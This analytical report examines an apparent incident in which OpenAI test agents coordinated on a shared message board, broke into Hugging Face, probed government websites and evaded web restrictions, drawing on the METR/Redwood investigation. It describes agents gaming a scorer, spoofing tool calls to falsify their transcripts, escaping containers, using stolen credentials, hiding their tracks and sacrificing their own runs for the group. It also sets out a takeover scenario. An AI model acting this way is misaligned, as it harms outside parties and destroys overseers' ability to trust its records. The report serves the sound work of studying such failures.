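OpenAI and Hugging Face mostly agree on the events they both recorded. Hugging Face says the attacker spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure. According to OpenAI, an agent first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, which was 2.4 days before the last action Hugging Face recovered.

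Hugging Face's times also help refine OpenAI's figure of less than 13 hours for the agents' spread from one server to several clusters. According to Noze's summary of Hugging Face's account, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights in several clusters at 22:43 on 11 July, about six and a half hours after OpenAI's time for the first command. OpenAI may have been counting to a later point, when the access was wider, but a defender who relied on its figure would overestimate the time available to respond.

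The companies' statements about source code are harder to reconcile. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to code) or branches (parallel versions of it). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that an agent modified a private repository, and with the merge request, which noze also mentions. Hugging Face may have meant that no change survived or reached its main code. Both companies agree that the agents did not alter the software Hugging Face releases.

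Hugging Face's timeline cites OpenAI's July post for the escape from the sandbox, so it is not independent evidence of the escape. The timeline also begins too late to include the repository that OpenAI's agents created on Hugging Face on 26 May. Hugging Face's servers presumably recorded that activity, but it would have looked like ordinary user activity.

The accounts also leave it unclear why the attack ended. The last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered came after its security team had cut the attacker's network access. But Fortune (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated with it, found that many of the agents ceased to exist during the attack, probably because OpenAI had shut down their tests without realising what they were doing. Hugging Face's daily counts fit this finding, since activity had halved by 12 July, but they would also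 fit agents that had already obtained most of what they were seeking. A victim cannot tell from its own logs whether traffic fell because the attackers gave up or because their developer shut them down.

### Agents on public wikis

Unlike Hugging Face, the four researchers who found OpenAI's agents in early September had no break-in to investigate and no victim's private logs. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes the discovery by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The agents were working on what appeared to be a web-research benchmark. They had worked out that they could edit public wikis, and had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages about their tasks.

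The main site was DSEWiki, an obscure German-language wiki about programming. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), the activity began in May, and the agents' environment should have let them read the internet but not write to it. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts across the sites they examined and suspected agents of making roughly 17,000 edits. When the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages, the agents continued and, according to SecurityWeek, changed the style of their posts to avoid the deletions.

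Wikis suit this kind of investigation because they usually keep a dated history of every edit. In this case, the messages also contained clues to their origin. A security executive quoted by SecurityWeek said the agents had run on Microsoft's Azure cloud and identified themselves as OpenAI systems. OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own.

Other researchers traced the activity to a dozen more sites. Fortune (2026) reports that they found close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. They also found that agents had got past anti-bot restrictions on an FBI crime database by using access keys that other people had left exposed online. The researchers added that this was not a hack of a private database. The FBI publishes the figures, and almost anyone can apply for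 a key.

### Transluce and the government sites

In September, Transluce, a San Francisco research lab that monitors AI activity, reported that OpenAI's agents had probed data providers for security flaws during routine tasks (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*). The agents were looking for facts, and when they couldn't get them the normal way, some started testing the site for weaknesses. The tasks had nothing to do with hacking, so a test's instructions to attack something cannot explain why an agent attacks a statistics site.

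One of Transluce's cases concerned the US Department of Education. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* distinguishes it from two other US cases that the press reported at the same time. OpenAI confirmed those two, and neither involved an attempt to exploit a flaw.

Library and Archives Canada came next, on 30 September. The evidence came from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese national web archive, which had captured 899 requests to the Canadian library's collection search on 28 May and 9 June, according to Business Standard's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website*. A web archive saves a page by fetching it, often because someone has asked it to. The agents were probably using the archive to open pages they could not reach directly. If so, the library's own logs would show the requests coming from Portugal, and only the archive would have had any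 record of who was making them.

The 899 searches were for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Narcity's *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports that thirteen of them contained attack code meant to find weaknesses in the search function. All thirteen attempts apparently failed.

| Site | What happened | OpenAI's reply | Government's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), two sites | Agents read public information | Confirmed; found no use of accounts and no access to non-public data | Agents accessed no non-public information |
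| Census Bureau | Agents read public data with developers' credentials found online | Confirmed | No immediate response |
| Education Department, Office for Civil Rights | Failed, rudimentary attack | Still investigating | No impact on website or databases |
| Library and Archives Canada | 899 searches, 13 with attack code | Reviewing the findings; had briefed Canadian officials | No indication of a compromise |

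Transluce's confidence varied from case to case. It said the agent at the Education Department appeared to come from OpenAI. It did "not confidently attribute" the attempts in the Canadian case to the company, and said only that the tactics matched activity from about the same time that it had previously attributed to OpenAI. It also warned that it was unclear who was behind some activity on other federal and state systems. Headlines rarely include these qualifications, so readers could take all of the cases as equally certain.

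OpenAI said it was aware of reports that its models had tried to access public information on Canadian government sites, but it neither accepted nor rejected responsibility. The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the slow pace of the company's wider review, which he said involved working through "petabytes of agent activity logs". That volume is a fair reason for delay, but the delay meant that outsiders had named affected sites before OpenAI finished searching its own records.

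### Asymmetric Security and the missing records

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, made a much broader claim on 1 October, when it said OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites between March and 20 September. These included the websites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. The list also includes the FBI's crime data service, so at least one of the sites was probably not a new discovery. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026), the company did the work in 48 hours, after news of the Australian and Education Department cases.

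Asymmetric's data came from public services that the agents had used as go-betweens. Some of these services open a web page on a user's behalf to check it for malware, and others test how a program communicates with a website. An agent with restricted access could combine them to get most of what a normal browser would provide. The services sometimes published a record of the agent's requests, and Asymmetric used these records to infer the original tasks, which were harmless. The agents had been looking for Australian health and prescription statistics, UN trade figures and data on American universities.

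Most of the information the agents collected was public, but Asymmetric also found attempts to locate exposed configuration files, and says that agents got into staging environments, the private test versions of live websites.

The dates matter if the attribution is right. March is before the date of the first file OpenAI found in its package store, 20 April. And 20 September is two months after the company shut down the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, so the agents would have kept working around their web restrictions after the shutdown.

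Press coverage focused most on the claim that agents had covered their tracks. The agents had opened private accounts on a scanning service, which hid their searches from public view, and created temporary email inboxes, one of which deleted itself after 48 hours. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* reports, well below its headline, that Asymmetric could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

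The caution is justified, because there are ordinary reasons to do both. An agent that needs an email address to register for a service will use any free inbox it can find, and such inboxes commonly expire. Asymmetric itself thought a private account might unlock extra features. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* notes that the company could not rule out the test's restrictions as the cause.

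Records that are not public may still exist. The operator of the scanning service may still have the agents' searches, and OpenAI should have the agents' side of the exchange in its transcripts if it kept them. Asymmetric is right that nobody can rule out access to sensitive data from public information alone, but that limit is not evidence that such access took place.

The attribution is difficult to assess. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric did not explain in detail how it reached its conclusions and that no outside expert had confirmed them. OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research tasks. In saying this, OpenAI came close to accepting that some of the activity was its own, but it did not say which of the 55 sites it meant. The SEC, one of the 55, said the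 agents had accessed no private information. The CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic did not respond to reporters.

### From similar behaviour to a named developer

Transluce reasons that the agents at the Canadian library may have been OpenAI's, since they behaved as OpenAI's agents are known to behave, and at about the same time. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other agents also behave that way.

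A clue better identifies who was responsible when others are unlikely to have left it. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten OpenAI agents with restricted web access would get a web archive to fetch a page for them, as would six in ten agents from other developers. Finding such a request would then multiply the odds that OpenAI was responsible by only 1.5. Finding the name of a server inside OpenAI's research network would multiply them by a very large number, because hardly anyone else could have left it.

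Several weak clues can be little better evidence than one if they have the same cause. An agent that can read the web but not write to it has a reason to use an archive, a scanning service and a throwaway inbox, so all three may follow from that one restriction. Any developer that tests its agents under similar restrictions might see the same tricks. Several developers also use the same outside testing company, Irregular, so even a shared test set-up would not identify a single developer.

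The clues in the wiki case were stronger, but they also had weaknesses. Azure has many customers, and some of them run OpenAI's models there for their own purposes. A model can also be wrong about who made it, since its training data may include text written by other models, and anyone can type a company's name into a wiki. The volume of messages made the case persuasive. It would have been strange for someone to spend months faking thousands of messages about the same set of tasks, from agents that called themselves OpenAI systems, on a site that hardly anyone read.

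The Canadian requests could also have come from another developer's agent, or from a customer's agent running on an OpenAI model, in which case OpenAI would have built the model but not run the test. A person with an ordinary vulnerability scanner is less likely, because 886 of the 899 requests contained no attack code and all the searches were for the same seven years of divorce records, which suggests the sender wanted an answer. The sender is also unlikely to have been imitating the published cases, since the requests came months before anyone reported this behaviour.

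OpenAI confirmed the wiki case, which should give the researchers' other claims some credibility. OpenAI also has a strong incentive to deny any accusation it knows to be false, and none of its reported replies about Canada, the Education Department or Asymmetric's list is a denial, though it may not yet have known whether those accusations were true. The confirmed cases are biased toward OpenAI, because people who search for tricks its agents are known to use will mostly find agents that resemble them, and could miss another developer's agents altogether.

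Researchers could measure how distinctive these tricks are by giving agents from several developers the same research tasks under the same web restrictions and counting how often each agent used the tricks. For the Canadian case, it would be quicker for OpenAI to search its transcripts from 28 May and 9 June for the archive's address. If hundreds of requests matched in both content and time, that would settle the question. Finding nothing would clear the company only if its logs for those two days were complete.

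## The agents' own messages and reasoning: the METR and Redwood investigation

Hugging Face could not tell from its logs how many agents had attacked it, or why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, looked for the answers in the agents' messages to each other and their written reasoning. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

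The investigators had a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought. When they found where an agent wrote a message in a transcript, they could compare what it told the other agents with its reasoning at the time. Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators used AI agents for most of the reading, and METR warns that these agents made mistakes.

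About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at least nine in ten never used this board. The researchers mostly saw transcripts from agents that did use it, so the share that joined can't be used to estimate how often the model would attack somebody when working alone. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

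### From an impossible task to Hugging Face

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had to retrieve a flag by exploiting a particular bug in a target program, but the program discarded the only output the bug could affect, so the bug could never reveal the flag. The agent spent hours looking for another way. It noticed that other agents were using the same package store and could read the names of any folders it created there. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas.

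Another board had opened about five hours earlier, but this one became far more popular. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that they could calculate the flags from public information about the benchmark, and another later confirmed this on its own target. According to METR's summary, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They could have submitted their calculated flags and passed.

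They did not, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts for use of the intended bug. An agent that had seen its calculated flag called itself "poisoned". It expected to fail because the flag appeared too early in its transcript, even if it later staged a convincing capture. The agents went on to attack Hugging Face largely to get round this transcript check, which OpenAI had not set up. Nobody could have learned this motive from the commands alone.

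On the morning of 9 July a new agent with the same task found the board. It had a much larger budget and could keep working for longer, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. Around this time PHASEONE10841 noticed a dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at CyberGym, the related benchmark. The dataset's owner had to approve each reader, so PHASEONE10841 asked the board whether anyone had a Hugging Face login.

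An agent called 38148c took up the search the next day, probably on another agent's orders, and soon found working credentials. Before breaking in, some agents spent 10 July requesting access to private datasets in the ordinary way. A few requests succeeded. Others got no answer, or Hugging Face rejected them as coming from bots.

Early on 11 July, 38148c found the flaw that exposed a Hugging Face server's secrets. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it. A third dropped its own project, raised an alert and set up a place on the board for organising the attack. Hundreds of agents then switched to the attack. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. By then, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack. JAN183411 and an agent named LILY then assigned others to different parts of it.

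The attack grew out of a request for a login, and no agent in METR's chronology planned it from the start. An attack that develops this way is harder to prevent by watching for a plan. The most suspicious step before 11 July was searching for other people's credentials, which agents had already been doing in May.

### How the agents divided the work

An agent whose name OpenAI partly redacted took over from PHASEONE10841 and became the board's most important early coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the researchers sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

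It set agents to work on three ways of making a cheat look legitimate: replacing the target with an easier one, tampering with transcripts, and tampering with the scoring. These projects accounted for most of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules as they worked. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and they called the agent responsible for a shared file or job its "owner". In one case, a modified target disappeared from the store while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write there. It looked up what agents had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, waited in case anyone vetoed this, and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate.

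Most of the traffic was less organised than this. METR sorted the messages by their opening words and counted about 37,000 that shared information or ideas and 19,000 questions and requests, but only 3,800 that were explicitly about coordination. The rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none, and went ahead. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and 19 had published keys by the end of the day. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

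Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the sweeping claim in *Import AI 471* (2026) that "humans are much worse than AI systems at coordinating" and wrote that the attack displayed a culture of emergent cooperation. The agents built a filing system out of folder names in four days, and over a thousand people who had never met would struggle even to agree on one in that time.

METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. By 13 July, though, they still had no general way to get past the imagined scorer, and the researchers could not tell how much the coordination had helped or distracted them. The agents also spread each other's mistakes. Their containers sometimes reset without warning, and some agents announced, with little evidence, when the next wave of resets would come. Others rushed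 their plans to be ready for a wave that did not arrive.

### Agents that risked their own runs

Some of the board's experiments required an agent to put its own task at risk. For example, an agent could leave behind a small program that would report to the board on how the scorer operated once scoring began. The agent would have stopped running by then, so it would gain nothing from the report, and a fault in the program could make it fail its task.

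Agents did this anyway, and the coordinator appointed recruiters to find more of them. The recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to shut down its own target in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned, that the result would "save hundreds" and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to go through with the plan. An agent called 53927 volunteered to try to force a container reset, but its transcript ends just after the attempt and it never reported back.

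Clark calls this "enlightened self-sacrifice". The phrase fits some of the reasoning, such as when one agent called it altruistic to leave a reporting program behind. But many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. One that agreed to end its run early, despite a very large remaining budget, reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero" because it was poisoned. By contrast, the agent that had invented the reporting programs still expected to pass. It prepared an ambitious program of its own, but deleted it shortly before submitting, after weighing the risk to its task against the value of the information.

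Training may also explain the agents' helpfulness. OpenAI's technical report describes the internal research model as trained to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration". One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents might have treated messages from other agents as instructions because they had been trained to collaborate in some settings. The investigation did not cover training, so METR leaves this open. The transcripts do show that agents said they were willing to fail their own tasks often enough for other agents to base projects on that willingness.

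### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The first public explanation, in OpenAI's statement of 21 July, was that the agents were trying to steal the answers. The press soon repeated it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that the models had hacked Hugging Face "to steal the answers to a benchmark". OpenAI's August report described the target more broadly, saying that the agents expected to find "models, datasets, and solutions" there.

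METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. To test this, the researchers had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining, and label every reason each agent gave:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or access to it | 97 |
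| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents mentioned the scorer, and nearly as many mentioned solutions or earlier attempts. The difference between the two accounts depends on a second judgement, in which the analyst picked one main motive for each agent. It picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent that opened a record of somebody else's attempt might have wanted to copy the solution or to see how the scorer had treated it.

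The material the agents took does not settle the question either, since the private CyberGym files and the customers' challenge solutions would interest an agent with either motive. According to OpenAI, an agent in training had already searched Hugging Face for a missing file on 13 May, because it reasoned that the exercise had probably come from there.

The better argument for METR's account is that stolen answers would have been little use to many of these agents. They could already calculate their flags. Many were also confident that their task was impossible, and an impossible task has no legitimate solution to steal. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the intended bug, and agents with such tasks were the most likely to end up on the board.

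This argument doesn't cover every agent. If a task was possible, a working solution from Hugging Face would have satisfied the scorer the agents imagined. JAN183411, which went on to coordinate much of the attack, wrote that it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task" and hoped that even failed attempts might contain new ideas. It seems to have been looking for a solution more than for the scorer's code.

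Both accounts can therefore be true, for different agents and sometimes for the same one. METR's account of what most agents were trying to achieve is better supported, because it draws on their reasoning when they joined, and it shows that "stealing the answers" is too simple a description. Moving the answer keys somewhere safer would have removed only one of the reasons for the attack. Telling the agents how scoring really worked might have prevented more of it, but OpenAI would then probably have recorded many false passes.

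### What the agents knew, and whom they tried to deceive

The task instructions told the agents to use only the intended bug and warned that any other route would fail. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the researchers often found agents acknowledging that they were doing something unintended. They found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

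This rules out the most innocent explanation, that the agents mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise. It is stronger evidence than a hostile-looking command would be, but it is still only what the agents wrote. The sample is also too small to show how many of the 700 wrote something similar.

Ethical concerns seldom changed what an agent did. METR describes one agent that came across datasets another agent had apparently uploaded to run commands at Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious activity and decided to stay away. A second agent found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials.

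One agent found email credentials on the machine that the group had taken over at Modal and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), so it asked the board for consent. Another agent, 38148C, vetoed the idea, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it was apparently the same one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset. Whatever restrained these agents applied much more strongly to deceiving a person by email than to breaking into a company's servers.

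No agent tried to warn a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it but gave up because it was not their task or because they saw no way to reach anyone. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. Since no user was present during these tests, a reporting channel might have helped a little, but the agents so rarely thought of reporting that they probably would have seldom used it.

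At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and some succeeded in small tests. In the cases the researchers saw, their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Reasoning about deceiving people was rare and weak. In one of the clearest examples, an agent described its malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository as temporary diagnostics.

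The deception could still have misled people, because human investigators read the transcripts that the agents wanted to falsify. But the finding does suggest that these agents were not hiding a longer-term plan from OpenAI. Their lack of interest in disguising their chains of thought also suggests this, since a schemer that expected people to read them would have had good reason to try.

### Alarm and deflation

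According to Platformer, the first "holy shit" messages appeared on social media within hours of the report, and an argument followed over whether lawmakers should move faster on ways to control the pace of AI development. Cotra helped start that argument with a post that gave her own views, not METR's.

She found a large group of agents pursuing joint projects that outlasted individual agents. She had expected only a few that had escaped separately and gone looking for answers. She felt that this incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or read an answer file.

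In Cotra's scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, using the company's computers. They compromise the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. The company hands more of its work to those models, until the group controls how the next ones are built. By then, governments and armies may also depend on the models. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. Some readers mistook this for a prediction of takeover in that time. She also thought a future group might hide so well that nobody would get another warning this clear.

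A less alarming interpretation is that the agents were trying to pass a test and went about it badly. Before METR's report came out, the blog Astral Codex Ten called the incident "a textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing task success in unintended ways. OpenAI similarly describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation.

METR's evidence supports much of this. The board's large projects were all aimed at passing ExploitGym. The early coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the test targets, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when its helpers found no connection between the two. An agent seeking power for its own sake would have had less reason to lose interest in a company it had just broken into.

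But "only pursuing their task" is a poor description of agents that gave up their own chances to help others with different tasks. At the least, their aim had widened from passing one test to helping the whole group pass. Even if the description were accurate, it would not be very reassuring, because an attack can do serious harm whatever its motive. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the attack did no major damage to Hugging Face, but that the harm might have been far greater if the agents had chosen a more critical target with weaker security.

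Cotra's claim about the distance to takeover is hard to assess because there is no agreed scale for it. Her argument depends on whether agents that worked this hard to fool a scorer would have worked as hard to fool people who stood in their way. She thinks they easily could have. The transcripts can't show whether she is right, because these agents believed a program would judge them. The researchers couldn't test the same model with a human judge because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

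## Gaps, altered records and AI readers: how far the transcripts can be trusted

METR's account of the agents' goals depends on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI chose to hand over. Some of the agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, did most of the reading. The investigators disclosed all of this, and their appendices contain enough numbers to work out which findings it weakens.

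### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

When the investigators began on 29 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and by the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts and a full copy of the board. OpenAI did not explain how it had picked the transcripts until the next visit, a week later. It had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain, the machine at Modal or the flaws that the agents exploited.

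Searching transcripts for keywords is a sensible way to find attackers quickly, but a percentage calculated from the results describes only agents whose transcripts contain those keywords. It would leave out an agent that helped the attack without using them.

The investigators checked how complete their set of transcripts was by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced a quarter of them, which narrows the range to roughly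 20–30%. The investigators had therefore been writing about the attack without the transcripts behind most of the messages about it.

They had already asked for broader data on 3 August, and had offered to go ahead without it as long as their report described what was missing. OpenAI accepted because it expected the full data to take a long time to assemble. After the test, it instead collected 1,196 transcripts using a much simpler rule, which was to include every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the address of the main message board. The internal research model produced 1,074 and GPT-5.6 Sol 122.

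The larger set of transcripts changed the findings substantially. The investigators discovered only on the last visit that agents had falsified entries in their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was the name of an agent, usually the board's most important early coordinator. They had assumed it was a stage in some project. After the second visit they had still been very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With transcripts from nearly all the agents that wrote messages, they could trace a message from its writer to the agents that acted on it, and so work out who had given orders to whom.

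Some of the published findings still come from the smaller set. For example, the conclusion that agents knew they were out of bounds is based on 10 to 30 of the original 285 transcripts. Selecting transcripts by keyword probably matters little for that conclusion, because it concerns what attackers were thinking and the keywords were designed to find attackers. It matters more for the examples of agents evading security checks. The investigators searched for these again in the larger set but had no time to read most of the results.

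### What is missing

Even the larger set is incomplete, because the agents' containers sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state. Each reset also rolled back the agent's memory and deleted the matching part of its transcript, but any messages the agent had posted since that earlier state stayed on the board. One agent found its own messages there and noted that it did not remember sending them.

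METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of what agents did after they found the board. Its calculation gave a loss of 7.5% of their running time. METR considers that figure too high as a measure of lost activity, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so outsiders cannot check the correction.

Other transcripts stop too early. The investigators found messages that agents had apparently posted 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after their transcripts ended. A background program wrote the three-and-a-half-hour message, so that agent may have finished by then. The missing endings could matter more than their length suggests, because an agent submits its answer at the end of a run. The investigators also did not look carefully at which cheats the agents finally used, so readers know much more about how the agents planned to fool the scorer than about what they submitted.

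The copy of the board is incomplete too. Agents left messages in other parts of the package store and exchanged some files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the copy holds at least 95% of the messages that passed through the store. METR's understanding is consistent with this estimate, but METR did not check it carefully. The investigators identified 5,855 files on the board and decoded 4,489 of them, but ran or inspected far fewer.

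Almost everything from before 6 July is missing because OpenAI's rebuild of the package store wiped the earlier message board. The investigators saw one transcript from before the rebuild and took OpenAI's word that no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July were missing.

The old messages may still exist, however. Responders had preserved the old server's storage, and the table of events in OpenAI's technical report gives times to the minute for several messages on the earlier boards, so OpenAI must have some record of them. It does not say how much of the text survives. Those messages would be worth reading because the internal research model was in training while agents posted them.

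### The check on 100 messages

On their last visit, the investigators repeated the tracing test with the larger set. They picked 100 messages at random, excluding pieces of files, and had an AI agent search for the exact command that posted each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the command | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
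| Found the agent, but a reset erased the command | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the command, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably posted the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These rows add up to 101. METR's text gives six messages with a known agent but no command, while its table lists seven, so METR probably counted one message twice.

METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity. It gives no margin of error. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97% for 93 out of 100, and from about 94.6% to just under 100% for 99 out of 100.

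If the agents in the set had written 97% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would still include no more than one message by a missing agent about one time in five. The sample therefore supports "about 95% or more" better than "well over 95%".

That is good enough to support statements about what hundreds of agents did, but not to rule out something rare. The board held more than 60,000 messages besides the files, so even 1% of them is over 600. For instance, METR found no agent that tried to warn a human, but a few attempts could have been lost in a reset or in the missing end of a transcript.

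The check also counts messages, so it mostly measures how well the set covers agents that posted often. An agent that read the board and acted on it without posting could never appear in the sample. The searching agent had instructions to try again with more creative methods when it failed, which may have led it to accept a few wrong matches.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available, so the investigators reconstructed them themselves.

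They looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, such as when it asked its machine for the date or received a web page with a current timestamp. Often this was possible only because the agent had internet access it was not supposed to have. They then assumed that the messages between two such moments were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 40 messages later, 10:20, they would place the tenth message at 10:05. These estimates are inaccurate when one step takes much longer than the others.

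To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such trials, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst error was about nine hours. The trials overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster together, so most trials took place where estimating was easy.

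The investigators also chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times. Their own times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments. Twenty actions are too few to show how often large errors occur, and METR warns that times near the start or end of a run may be off by hours.

The main events of the attack don't seem to be affected. METR dates the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials to around 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI dates it to 09:41. METR puts the first theft of secrets from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. METR took some technical details from the two companies' timelines, so the comparison is not a fully independent check.

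Conclusions about who did something first are less certain. Three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the agent whose method became popular, but METR says the recorded times may be wrong. One case appears to predate the board, which METR thinks is an error.

An accurate time can also mislead if nobody knows what the event was. OpenAI's table dates the first message written as a folder name to 16:01 on 8 July. According to METR, the agent that founded the main board found out around then that it could create folders, spent about seven hours testing what they could do, and did not ask for help until about 23:00. OpenAI's "message" may well have been one of those tests. A server log would show a new folder in either case, so investigators can tell what the folder was for only by reading the agent's reasoning.

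### Entries that the agents falsified

In a spoofed tool call, the transcript shows one command while the computer runs another, or shows output that the command did not produce. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Agents broke out of their containers and interfered with the software that runs their commands, then shared the method on the board.

The early version, from 9 July, could only add false text before the real output, so a reader would still see the real output. By 11 July, agents could suppress the real output, and later that morning they could run a different command from the one on record. In one test, the command on record should have printed a word and then paused, but the transcript shows a different word, returned at once.

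All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests like this one. The agents also had to set up the trick with commands that appear in the transcript, so a careful reader can tell when an agent became able to falsify its record, though not necessarily which later entries are false.

The true number is probably higher than 96. GPT-5.6 Sol did the counting, and the investigators came across several cases it had missed, including one by the agent that founded the board. Tampering may also have destroyed some of the evidence that it occurred. One agent's run ended about 22 seconds after its first successful spoof, probably because the agent had crashed something, and METR saw weak signs that such experiments caused some resets.

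METR argues that if agents had gone on to hide serious actions, it would have found some cases between the crude tests and a perfect deception. This is reasonable because hundreds of agents were sharing their methods in public view, and many were still unsure that spoofing would fool the scorer. But the argument depends on Sol recognising the intermediate cases, and Sol overlooked some of the crude tests.

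Agents also tried to change existing entries to remove the moment when they first saw a flag they had not earned. They edited the log files inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators received, which a separate system had recorded. METR found no agent that succeeded in altering the real record by 13 July.

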